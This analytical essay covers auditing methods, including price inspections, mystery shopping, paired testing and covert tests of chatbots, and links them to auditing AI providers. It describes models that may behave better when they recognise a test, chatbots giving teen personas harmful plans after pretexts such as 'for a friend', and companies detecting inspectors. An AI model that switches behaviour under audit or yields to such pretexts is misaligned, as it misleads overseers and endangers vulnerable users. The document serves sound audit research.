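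A shop's response to an inspector's report of errors is better evidence of its attitude. K104.7's *Seven North Carolina Retailers Fined for Price Scanning Overcharges in Third Quarter* (2025) describes a Target store in Raleigh where an inspector found 11 overcharges among 100 items in July. An inspection a month later found 14 overcharges and an error rate of 4.67 per cent, which implies a sample of 300. The store knew about the problem by then, but its error rate had more than halved, which looks more like an incomplete fix than a refusal to act. Without a count of undercharges, these figures also cannot show whether the errors favoured the store.

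Staff shortages are a common and sometimes valid excuse for pricing errors. North Carolina's agriculture commissioner partly blamed them for a 26 per cent rise in failed price inspections, according to RetailWire's *‘Significant increase’ in scanning errors found at North Carolina stores* (2022). A shortage explains why errors last longer, but not why a shop would correct its undercharges promptly and leave its overcharges alone.

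Complaints can show that a shop knew about an error, but they are poor evidence of whether its errors mostly favor the shop, because customers have little reason to report a price that is too low. To prove intent, investigators usually need evidence from outside the sample, such as a manager's instruction or, in the Mepco case, an altered circuit board.

### Penalties without proof of intent

Regulators can act without first establishing intent. NIST defines a misrepresented price by comparing the price charged with the advertised price, regardless of what the shop knew. Handbook 44 likewise treats a set of pumps whose errors predominantly favour the station as badly maintained, so the inspector need not show that anyone adjusted them on purpose.

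NIST's enforcement steps of notice, warning and stronger action then give a careless shop time to improve, provided its errors do not lean towards overcharges. The inspector should return within 30 business days of the notice, and a third inspection should follow within 60 business days. A shop that fails the third inspection should face a citation, a civil penalty or even prosecution. The inspector tells the shop that someone will return but not when. The shop has to pass two inspections in a row to get back to the normal schedule.

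Some errors are handled without going through the escalating enforcement steps. Store staff must correct a wrong price immediately, or the inspector orders them to stop selling the item. If the price is still wrong at a follow-up visit later that day or the next day, NIST recommends stronger action. It also allows action on a single large error or a confirmed complaint, without a sample.

Officials deciding on a penalty can consider the store's history, the size of its errors, how long it took to correct them, valid complaints and the overcharge ratio. NIST points out that the procedure is a model, not a law, and that agencies need not follow it. North Carolina works with a store whose overcharges exceed 2 per cent and fines it only if the problem persists on later visits. This protects a store that exceeds the limit once by chance.

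The ladder works less well against a shop that corrects its prices after a warning, passes two inspections and starts overcharging again once inspectors lose interest.

An AI auditor could follow much of this procedure by reporting a one-sided error to the provider, allowing a fixed time for a correction, and retesting on an undisclosed date. Auditors without legal powers can publish the result, but they need a regulator to impose a penalty.

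### Which AI errors pay the provider

The inspectors' test works only for errors that can favour either side. Billing is the closest match in AI. API customers usually pay by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model produces in one step. A model might produce "Morocco" as one token or build it from "Mor", "oc" and "co", and the customer sees the same word either way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, point out that a provider could report the three-token version when the model produced one token, and charge for all three.

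Their audit estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to produce each answer's exact text, and subtracts that estimate from the number the provider reports. The difference for answer i is E_i. It averages zero if the provider is honest. The auditor keeps a running score, M, that starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

M_i = M_(i−1) × (1 + λ_i × E_i)

Here λ_i is a weight that sets how much each difference changes the score. With an honest provider, the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5 per cent. If every answer had exactly one extra token and the weight were always 0.05, the score would pass 20 after 62 answers. In experiments with several open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues detected simulated overcharging within about 70 answers.

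This improves on the overcharge ratio because it reflects the size of each error, and because the auditor can check the score after every answer without raising the risk of a false accusation above 5 per cent. But the auditor must know the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which an ordinary customer usually cannot see. The method is therefore best suited to cases where anyone can download the model or a regulator can demand access. A high score does not prove fraud, because a software fault could also produce one.

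Reported billing mistakes have favoured both customers and providers. *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 to undercounting most customers' usage in the launch week of its GPT-6.2 models. After the correction, users would reach their limits 40 per cent faster on one model and 25 per cent faster on another. OpenAI did not charge them for the difference. *Anthropic’s Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million* (Sohail, 2026) describes a bill for that sum sent to a developer whose dashboard showed a charge of zero. This error favoured the provider, but a company that meant to cheat would be unlikely to choose an amount that any customer would notice.

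News stories are a biased sample of billing errors, because a huge bill attracts more attention than a small discount. Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (2026) reports an estimate of total overcharges. Without a matching figure for undercharges, readers can't tell from it whether billing errors favour the providers.

Sponsored recommendations are another case where errors in one direction make money. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both state that advertising should not influence their systems' ordinary answers. An auditor can test whether it does. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after being gently instructed to favour it. The experiment shows that models will follow such instructions,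 but not that any provider gives them. The paper also reports tests of four prompts that a user might add, the most effective of which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models. An auditor who phrases questions more carefully than most users could therefore miss the problem.

A system may favour an advertiser's products even when payment has no influence on its recommendations. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that training leads language models to overwhelmingly choose familiar brands when products are otherwise identical, and big advertisers tend to be familiar brands. The preference disappeared once the products differed in quality, so brand familiarity is a poor explanation if a system recommends a sponsor's product over a better one.

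An auditor could also ask the same shopping questions before and after a company starts to advertise, and apply the sign test to the answers that change. If 20 recommendations changed, and each was equally likely to move towards or away from the advertiser, the chance of 15 or more moving towards it would be about 2 per cent. The auditor would still have to rule out other causes, such as a price cut or a model update in the same week.

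For some faults, the direction of error that benefits the provider depends on how it bills the customer. Needlessly long answers bring in more money from an API customer who pays by the token, but cost the provider money when the user has a flat-rate subscription. Replacing the advertised model with a cheaper one saves the provider money in both cases.

Many serious AI errors have no such direction. A provider earns nothing from a wrong date or a dangerous dose of medicine, whether too high or too low. Unnecessary refusals and harmful answers are opposite mistakes, but the provider can lose customers over either, so the ratio between them mainly shows how cautious the system is. An auditor has to judge these errors by how often they occur and how much harm they do.

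### One-sided errors that everyone receives

A one-sided error need not be audit-dependent. A pump that is 5 cubic inches short for every buyer is also 5 cubic inches short for an inspector, so an announced inspection will reveal the error. A provider that pads every customer's bill by 3 per cent will pad the auditor's bill too. The Mepco pumps, however, were accurate at the quantities inspectors usually tested, so the inspectors found no errors to classify as over or under.

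A model can also behave differently under audit without its errors favouring one side. If it takes more care when it recognises a test, it may make fewer arithmetic mistakes for auditors than for users, and those mistakes may favour nobody in either setting. A sign test on the auditor's results would not reveal this difference, however many questions the auditor asked.

The direction of an error can still suggest where a provider might have a motive to treat auditors differently. A company could profit by overcharging only users, but it would gain little by giving them wrong dates. Billing and sponsored recommendations are therefore sensible places to look for deliberate special treatment. A model could also behave better because it recognises a test, even where the provider has nothing to gain.

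## Testing as an ordinary customer

To give auditors special treatment, a company or its software has to recognise either the auditor or the test. An inspector who buys as an ordinary customer tries to leave no clue to either. The test purchase in NIST's price-verification procedure is a simple example:

1. The inspector picks 10 to 50 items by the same counting method as in an open visit, and writes down each one's name and its marked or advertised price. The basket should include regular-priced goods, sale items, advertised specials and goods with a code that the clerk types in.
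2. At the checkout, the inspector pays without helping the clerk, keeps the original receipt, and notes the time, the lane and the clerk.
3. Before leaving, the inspector compares the receipt with the recorded prices and tells the management about the test. Many stores then refund the purchase.

Posing as an ordinary customer matters most when the store's computer has no price for an item. In an open inspection, the inspector normally replaces that item with the one next to it on the shelf. In a test purchase, the clerk has to charge something, and the receipt shows whether the price was right. The inspector's notes on the lane and clerk help distinguish one person's mistake from a store-wide fault.

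A small purchase is weak evidence about a store as a whole. If 10 per cent of the store's prices are wrong, a ten-item purchase will contain no errors about 35 per cent of the time. NIST applies its escalating penalties to samples of 50 or more items.

Revealing the test also makes the inspector less anonymous, because the staff will recognize them next time. An AI auditor does not have to identify themselves to anyone, but publishing the exact questions lets the provider search its logs for the accounts that sent them.

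### How reliable mystery shoppers are

A receipt shows whether the till charged the marked price, but mystery shoppers often have to judge something less clear-cut, such as whether a bank adviser explained the fees. The organisers make visits comparable by writing a script that sets out who the shopper is, what to ask for and what to reveal only if asked. They keep the scoring form to facts where possible, because two shoppers are more likely to agree on whether the adviser mentioned an exit fee than on whether the adviser was helpful. At Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing foundation, staff buy products anonymously for laboratories to test, and trained mystery shoppers try out services.

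Some of the best evidence on shoppers' accuracy comes from medicine, where researchers send trained actors to pose as patients. For *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (2002), Jeff Luck and John Peabody had actors secretly record their visits to Californian clinics and fill in a checklist straight afterwards. A reviewer independently scored the recordings and agreed with the actors on 91 per cent of the items.

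Their disagreements mostly raised the doctors' scores. The actors ticked 95 per cent of the checklist items that doctors had done, but also 15 per cent of those they had not. At those rates, a doctor who did only a fifth of the checklist would score 31 per cent. Someone testing a chatbot can save the whole conversation instead of relying on memory, though reviewers can still disagree about whether an answer was good.

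Staff sometimes spot the shopper. For *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz and colleagues sent actors on 298 visits to 152 American doctors who had agreed in advance to receive them. The doctors later reported suspecting an actor in about 13 per cent of the visits. That figure is only a rough guide to detection, because a doctor who expects an actor may suspect real patients too.

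A study can still be useful if staff detect 13 per cent of its shoppers. Suppose staff follow the rules in 90 per cent of visits when they spot the shopper and 60 per cent when they don't. The study will then find that staff follow the rules about 64 per cent of the time, slightly above the 60 per cent that ordinary customers get. If staff spotted half the shoppers, the figure would be 75 per cent. A shop's owner can estimate the detection rate by asking staff what they noticed, but an outside auditor of a chatbot usually can't correct for detection, because the provider can flag suspicious accounts without telling anyone.

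### Paired testing

A single mystery shopper who gets poor service cannot tell whether everyone gets it. Civil-rights groups and government researchers in the United States address this with paired testing, in which two testers differ in one trait, such as race, and are otherwise as alike as the organisers can make them. In a housing test, both report similar incomes, jobs and families. They separately contact the same letting agent about the same advertised flat, and each fills in a form without consulting the other.

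The largest such studies were done for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner and colleagues, 2013) reported on more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents mentioned about 11 per cent fewer available homes to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters, and showed Black renters about 4 per cent fewer. Few of those renters could have discovered this on their own, because an agent can be polite while mentioning eight homes instead of nine.

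Researchers summarise paired tests in two ways. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent treated the white tester better. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent treated the minority tester better:

Net = (tests favouring the white tester − tests favouring the minority tester) / all tests

Suppose 200 tests of Black and white renters produce 50 in which the white tester did better, 30 in which the Black tester did better and 120 with no difference. The gross measure is 25 per cent, and the net measure, which subtracts the 30 reverse cases, is 10 per cent. Some of the 50 are due to chance, since a landlord may have let the flat between the two visits or a different agent may have been on duty. If chance favours each tester equally often, the subtraction cancels it out. The sign test that applies to overcharges also works here. If the agents were even-handed,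 at least 50 of the 80 tests that showed a difference would favour the white tester only about 2 per cent of the time.

The net measure can also cancel out real discrimination. If a tenth of agents always favour white renters and another tenth always favour Black renters, perhaps in different neighbourhoods, the net measure is zero although a fifth of agents discriminate. The gross measure would include the agents who favour white renters, but it would also include cases of bad luck, so researchers often report both. They can also measure the effect of chance directly by sending two testers of the same race to one agent. HUD's study in 2000 tried this on a small scale with teams of three.

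Chance matters even more with a chatbot. Suppose an auditor sends each question from both a teenager's account and an adult's, and the system answers acceptably 80 per cent of the time whoever asks. Only the adult will get an acceptable answer in 16 per cent of the pairs, and only the teenager in another 16 per cent. An auditor who reported only the gross measure would accuse the provider of giving teenagers worse answers in about one case in six, even though it treats both groups alike.

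### Heckman's objection

The economist James Heckman argued that paired tests can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists. Organisers match testers on traits they can list, such as age and income, but a landlord or employer also reacts to traits the organisers cannot see or measure, such as how confidently someone speaks. The results can mislead if one group of testers is better on those traits on average. In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), Heckman showed that this can also happen when the averages are equal, if one group varies more than the other.

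Suppose a landlord ignores race and accepts anyone who scores at least 70 points. The organisers give every tester a background worth 60 points, and the tester's manner raises or lowers that score. The effect of manner averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 10 points among the white testers and 20 among the Black testers. A tester needs to gain at least 10 points from manner to be accepted. About 16 per cent of the white testers and 31 per cent of the Black testers will gain that many, so the landlord appears to favour Black applicants.

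If the organisers instead give everyone a background worth 80 points, a tester fails only by losing more than 10 points. In that case, 84 per cent of the white testers and 69 per cent of the Black testers succeed. The same landlord, applying the same rule, appears to discriminate in the opposite direction. The net measure does not correct this, because a systematic imbalance does not cancel out.

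In a 1993 review of employment tests, Heckman and Peter Siegelman had also pointed out that testers usually know what a study is meant to detect. A tester who expects a cold reception may behave in a way that produces one.

One reply is to use written applications instead of human testers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements with about 5,000 invented CVs and assigned the names at random. CVs with typically white names drew about 50 per cent more calls from employers than those with typically Black names. Using CVs removes any effect of the testers' manner or expectations, but Heckman's argument about variation still applies, because employers may believe that one group varies more than the other in ways a CV does not show.

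David Neumark offered a way to test for that in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). In the landlord example, the gap between the groups reversed when the applicants' backgrounds improved. If researchers send both strong and weak applications, they can estimate from the change in the gap how much the variation differs between the groups, and then remove the effect of that difference. The method assumes that a better qualification helps both groups equally. Neumark applied it to the data from the CV experiment and still found evidence of discrimination.

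Heckman's objection has less force against paired tests of a chatbot, because the auditor can send identical text from both accounts. But the accounts can still differ in other ways that may affect the system's replies, such as their age, past conversations, country and device. An auditor who compares a new teenage account with an adult account opened three years ago has changed both the user's age and the age of the account.

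### Many shoppers at the same moment

Online prices can change between visits, so researchers have extended paired testing by having many people look at the same product simultaneously. For *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak and colleagues (2014) recruited 300 people to search 16 retail and travel sites. Each time one of them ran a search, the researchers' computers ran the same search twice from browsers with no personal history. Any difference between those two browsers had to be noise, so the researchers counted only larger differences between the real user and the browsers as personalisation. They found personalisation on nine of the 16 sites.

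*Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), by Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, tested the American grocery-delivery service Instacart using only volunteers. At the same time, 437 people in four cities put the same items from the same store in their baskets. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. Some had as many as five, with the highest up to 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart replied that the differences came from randomised price tests and that it did not use shoppers' personal data to set prices. It ended the tests within weeks.

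The volunteers checked prices at the same time, which ruled out an ordinary price change and proved that customers were paying different prices. They could not prove why a particular person got a particular price. Random price experiments and prices based on a shopper's profile both give a high gross measure. The net measure can distinguish the two if the auditor compares people who differ in a trait the company might use, such as income, because random prices would favour rich and poor shoppers about equally often.

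### Buying from Temu

Test purchases contributed to the €200 million fine that the European Commission imposed on Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, in May 2026. The Commission fined Temu under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's assessment relied on general information about online retail and seriously underestimated how often shoppers would encounter illegal products.

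An independent testing organisation bought products for the Commission. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a "high percentage" of the baby toys posed medium to severe risks, such as parts that could choke a child. A senior official said some chargers overheated and caught fire, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026).

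The announcement gives neither the number of products nor the exact failure rates, so readers cannot use it to estimate how much of Temu's stock is unsafe. The Commission did not need a precise estimate to show that Temu's assessment was inadequate, and it also had customs and market-surveillance data that supported this conclusion. Temu contested the decision and called the fine "disproportionate", according to Davies's *EU fines Chinese e-commerce giant Temu €200 million for dangerous baby toys* (2026). In October the Commission accepted the company's plan to fix the problems. Temu will analyse the risks on its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

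*Testing reveals unsafe kids' toys, USB chargers and necklaces* (Castles, 2025) describes a separate test in which European consumer organisations bought 162 products from Temu and its rival Shein, choosing at random from each site's list of popular products. Popular listings suit a study of what shoppers are likely to see, since a random pick from the whole catalogue would include many things that hardly anyone buys. Euroconsumers' *Systemic failures in product compliance on TEMU and Shein* (2025) gives the results for 27 children's products, 27 USB chargers and 27 necklaces from each site. On Temu, 26 of the children's products and 26 of the chargers broke at least one rule, but none of the necklaces did.

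Twenty-seven purchases are enough to detect failures this common. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 26 failures out of 27 runs from 81 to 99.9 per cent, so chance cannot explain the result. The necklace result is less conclusive because, by the rule of three, a clean sample of 27 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11 per cent.

The failures ranged from bad labels to fire hazards. The laboratories rated eight of Temu's 27 children's products and five of its 27 chargers as high-severity failures. Many of the other chargers failed because they no longer fitted a socket properly after a drop test. CHOICE's *Stopping the rising flood of dangerous goods* reports an overall failure rate of 65 per cent for Temu. That figure averages three categories that the organisers chose and weighted equally, so it does not describe everything that Temu sells.

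Temu disputed the results for 18 of the toys and a necklace, but for none of the chargers. Its *Statement to Danish Consumer Council* (2025) counts 53 products that the testers had classed as non-compliant, one more than Euroconsumers counted, because it includes the necklace. Temu had removed all 53 from its European sites and was recalling nine. Such disputes are easier to settle than disputes about a chatbot, because a second laboratory can test the same product, while a chatbot may give a different answer the next time.

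### Posing as teenagers

Researchers who study how chatbots treat children usually create accounts for invented teenagers. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one each for mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. Its researchers recorded their screens during conversations with ChatGPT of up to two hours, following a list of 20 prompts, according to Commbox's *Fake friend*. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers often got an answer by saying it was "for a friend" or "for a presentation". The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave warnings, then gave detailed plans for drug use, severe dieting or self-injury, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

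The study's best-known figure, that 53 per cent of responses (638 out of 1,200) were harmful, comes from prompts the researchers sent repeatedly through the API, not from the teenagers' accounts. Using the API bypasses whatever protections the app applies to young users, so the evidence of what a 13-year-old could get from the app is the conversations on those accounts rather than the 53 per cent figure.

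CCDH ran another test after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new approach to sensitive requests. According to slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), 53 per cent of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 43 per cent for its predecessor. Each model received 120 prompts, so GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and its predecessor gave 52. If the answers were independent, two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 15 per cent of the time. The test is good evidence that GPT-5 still gave many harmful answers, but weak evidence that it was worse than its predecessor.

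CCDH next worked with the broadcaster CNN to test ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and bombings of synagogues. They ran each scenario on each chatbot twice from accounts in the United States and twice from accounts in the EU, which produced 720 responses, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their tests. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude actively discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses.

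With 72 responses per chatbot, the gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too large to be chance, but Perplexity and Meta AI differ by only about two responses. The test also shows why an auditor should test products as well as models. Gizmodo describes Snapchat's My AI as just a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet My AI refused more than half the time and ChatGPT did not.

Companies often reply that a test is out of date. In 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, used teenage accounts to test four chatbots and found them unsafe for mental health support. Meta said the test came before "important updates", according to Education Week (2025). That may be true, but the only way to check is to repeat the test.

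### Before and after a new safeguard

In July and early August 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts. On 18 August, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The researchers confirmed that their accounts had the new mode and sent the same prompts again. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

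Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, found that some answers improved after teen mode launched. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and more often told teenagers in distress to talk to an adult they trusted. But in cases where clinical reviewers thought a crisis service was needed, the share of responses naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent. Referrals to a specific kind of medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. A scoring form that gave credit only for advice to talk to a trusted adult would have shown an improvement and missed both declines.

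The fall in hotline referrals could more easily be due to chance if each round had few responses. With 100 independent responses per round, a difference of 10 points or more would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time. With 400 per round, that drops to less than 0.2 per cent.

Even a real fall in hotline numbers would not prove that the teen mode caused it. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, in which case adults would have seen fewer too. The researchers could have checked this by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds and subtracting any change in the adult results from the change in the teen results. The cause hardly matters to a parent who wants to know what ChatGPT does now, but OpenAI needs to know it to decide what to fix.

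The sharpest dispute was over whether OpenAI had kept its promise to notify parents in some high-risk situations. The testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert came. OpenAI told NPR that linked accounts take several hours to activate and that the researchers had not waited long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The institute's director, Tom Siegel, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert.

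Both sides may be partly right. The researchers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. If the alerts depend on an account's history, a test from new accounts will understate the protection that a long-standing user gets, but it will still be accurate for a teenager who signs up during a crisis. This difference could arise even if no one at OpenAI recognised the testers, because testers tend to have newer accounts than other people. An auditor can reduce the problem by opening accounts months in advance and using them for ordinary things.

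The testers also checked whether ChatGPT would notice a teenager who had registered as an adult. Over a week, they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about topics such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts switched to the teen mode. This is strong evidence that a child can spend a week in the adult version, but it is of little use for estimating how many do, because that depends on how many children give a false age and how the system responds to other kinds of accounts.

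The same limit applies to the hotline figures. Suppose one in 200 conversations with teenagers calls for a crisis hotline, and ChatGPT fails to name one in 77 per cent of those. Then about four in every 1,000 conversations with teenagers lack a hotline they should include. The testers measured the 77 per cent on conversations they wrote themselves, and only OpenAI has the records to estimate how often similar conversations happen.

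### When the company knows who is asking

A covert test records how a company treats someone it believes is a customer. To find out whether the company treats auditors better, someone also has to approach it openly and compare the results. The chatbot tests were all covert, so the hotline rate of 23 per cent applies only to disguised testers, and the rate for declared auditors is unknown. The researchers also cannot be sure that the disguise worked.

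The consumer organisations that tested Temu and Shein tried both approaches, but with complaints rather than purchases. According to Euroconsumers, its Belgian member, Testachats/Testaankoop, first reported products with serious defects under its own name. Shein removed them within days and Temu after several weeks. When the organisation then reported faulty products as an ordinary consumer, both companies sent standard replies and took no action.

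The two sets of complaints differed in content as well as sender, which may explain why the companies appeared to take a complaint seriously only when they knew that a watchdog had sent it. The organisation reported serious defects under its own name, while the "ordinary" consumer reported visible faults, such as a missing CE mark, the symbol that declares a product meets EU rules. Temu's letter describes four consumer reports that contained no technical evidence. The company checked each against the seller's documents, which appeared to be in order, and says it acted immediately once it had the technical material.

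Temu's explanation accounts for the difference without any favouritism towards watchdogs, but relying on sellers' paperwork still led Temu to dismiss two correct complaints. Of the four reports, these were the two about chargers, one with a plug pin that bent and one with a casing that cracked when dropped. Both chargers had already failed in the laboratory, and Temu did not dispute those results.

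A test could separate the effect of the complainant's identity from that of the evidence. The organisation would write up each fault once, with photographs and a laboratory report, and toss a coin to decide whether to send the complaint under its own name or a private individual's. If the companies still acted faster on complaints sent under the organisation's name, the name would be the reason.

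## Companies that treated inspectors differently

Temu and Shein may have had innocent reasons for acting faster on a watchdog's complaints than on a consumer's. In better-documented cases, admissions or internal records show that a company prepared for its inspectors. Special treatment of this kind has three parts:

- a **signal** that reveals the inspector or the test
- a **switch** in behaviour when the signal appears
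- a **gain** from switching back afterwards

In the Mepco case, the signal was a round number of gallons, the switch was to delivering full measure, and the gain was the petrol that other customers paid for but never received. A shop that overcharges everybody also gains, but it doesn't respond to a signal. If a provider's API happens to run a newer model than its app, auditors may get better answers, but the difference is more likely accidental if the provider gains nothing from it.

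### Volkswagen and the laboratory cycle

To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer has to show in a laboratory test that the model meets emissions limits. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during testing. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that damage the lungs. Weaker controls benefited the company because some of these systems burn extra fuel to clean themselves and others use up a fluid that the owner has to refill.

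A small university study started the investigation. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, asked engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Thompson, Carder and colleagues checked the cars for fault codes and found none before running the tests reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They then fitted portable instruments and drove five Californian routes, which covered a motorway, a mountain road and the centres of three cities. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Two of the cars also took the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory.

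| Car | Laboratory test, as a multiple of the limit | Five road routes, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C | Not in the laboratory comparison | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road |

Cars A and B both passed in the laboratory and failed badly on the road, so one faulty car could not explain the difference. Cold starts could not explain it either, because they normally raise these emissions and only the laboratory test included one. Car A polluted more while burning soot out of its filter, but that added at most about 90 per cent, far too little to account for a 15-fold excess.

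Car B averaged six times the limit on the long trip but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so its equipment could work outside a laboratory. A gap between laboratory and road results does not prove cheating by itself. Car C, for example, exceeded the limit only on the mountain road, and a steep climb demands more of an engine than the laboratory schedule does.

Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars, did not name their makers, and accused nobody. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two worst were Volkswagens. Like a black-box audit, the study measured a difference without revealing its cause. The EPA and the California regulator followed it up, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. When they demanded an explanation,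 Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had rigged the cars, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*.

The regulators then stopped relying on a test that every carmaker knew in advance. In a letter of 25 September, EPA (2015) told manufacturers to expect tests beyond the standard ones, using any driving pattern that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. Christopher Grundler, an EPA director, said in Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are."

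A secret speed schedule removes only one signal. Software could still recognise a laboratory if, for instance, only two wheels turn. A road test removes that signal too, and European officials were already working on one. ICCT (2014) combined the American results with data from Europe, covering 15 cars and 97 trips in total. Nearly all the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was preparing to add real driving to the approval process.

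### Uber and the officials' phones

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without the permits it needed. On 5 December a city official stood outside a concert hall and booked four Uber rides within half an hour. The driver cancelled each time. If drivers independently cancel one ride in ten, four cancellations in a row would happen once in 10,000 attempts. But cancellations on a busy evening are not independent, and the official could not tell whether nearby concertgoers were having the same trouble.

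In March 2017, the New York Times reported that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials from their account and location data. Uber showed these officials a false version of its app and refused to send them cars. This let it carry paying customers while inspectors struggled to catch a driver in the act.

The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found from Uber's own records that the company had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials. Greyball blocked 29 ride requests in two weeks. Uber left the tags in place until April 2015, when it received a permit.

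Uber defended the program as a security measure. A spokesperson told AFP (2017) that it denied rides to "fraudulent users" who broke the terms of service, such as people who wanted to hurt drivers and competitors who wanted to disrupt the business. The company also said it had used Greyball in cities where its service was not banned, mainly to protect drivers. Sullivan (2017), Uber's chief security officer, wrote in *An update on “greyballing”* that showing some riders a different app had also helped the company test new features, run promotions and prevent fraud. He said Uber would no longer allow anyone to use the technology against local regulators.

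In Portland, all but one of the tagged accounts belonged to officials, so these uses, though plausible for such a tool, do not describe what happened there. The city also did not consider Uber's right to operate an open question, since it had ordered the company to stop and gone to court.

Portland also checked whether Uber or its rival Lyft had continued to favour inspectors after April 2015. A company could, for example, recognise an inspector's account and send its best driver, but it could not do this at the airport, where inspectors walked up to drivers in a waiting area without using the app. The city compared inspections made through the app with those at the airport and found similar failures at similar rates, and no marked difference in the drivers' ages or experience.

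The comparison was sensible, but it relied on the companies for the drivers' ages and length of service. It was also reliable only if airport drivers resembled drivers elsewhere. If airport drivers were generally better, inspectors could have received unusually good drivers in the city and seen no difference. The bureau acknowledged that its result did not prove that nobody had used such software, since it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

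Other cities had less evidence. Portland sent a survey to 60 agencies and received 17 replies. Seven agencies suspected ride-hailing companies of using such software against them, and four said they had evidence. One had only an impression that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors. Agencies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so these numbers don't reliably show how widespread the practice was.

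Portland imposed no fine, according to Reuters' *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017).

### Meta and the searches that regulators ran

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs the Ad Library, a database where anyone can search the advertisements on its platforms by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to see how many scam advertisements Meta was letting through, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. The company estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue.

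Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026, first published in December 2025) uses internal documents to describe what Meta did next. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams in the Ad Library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 of these advertisements in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator publicly praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the requirement.

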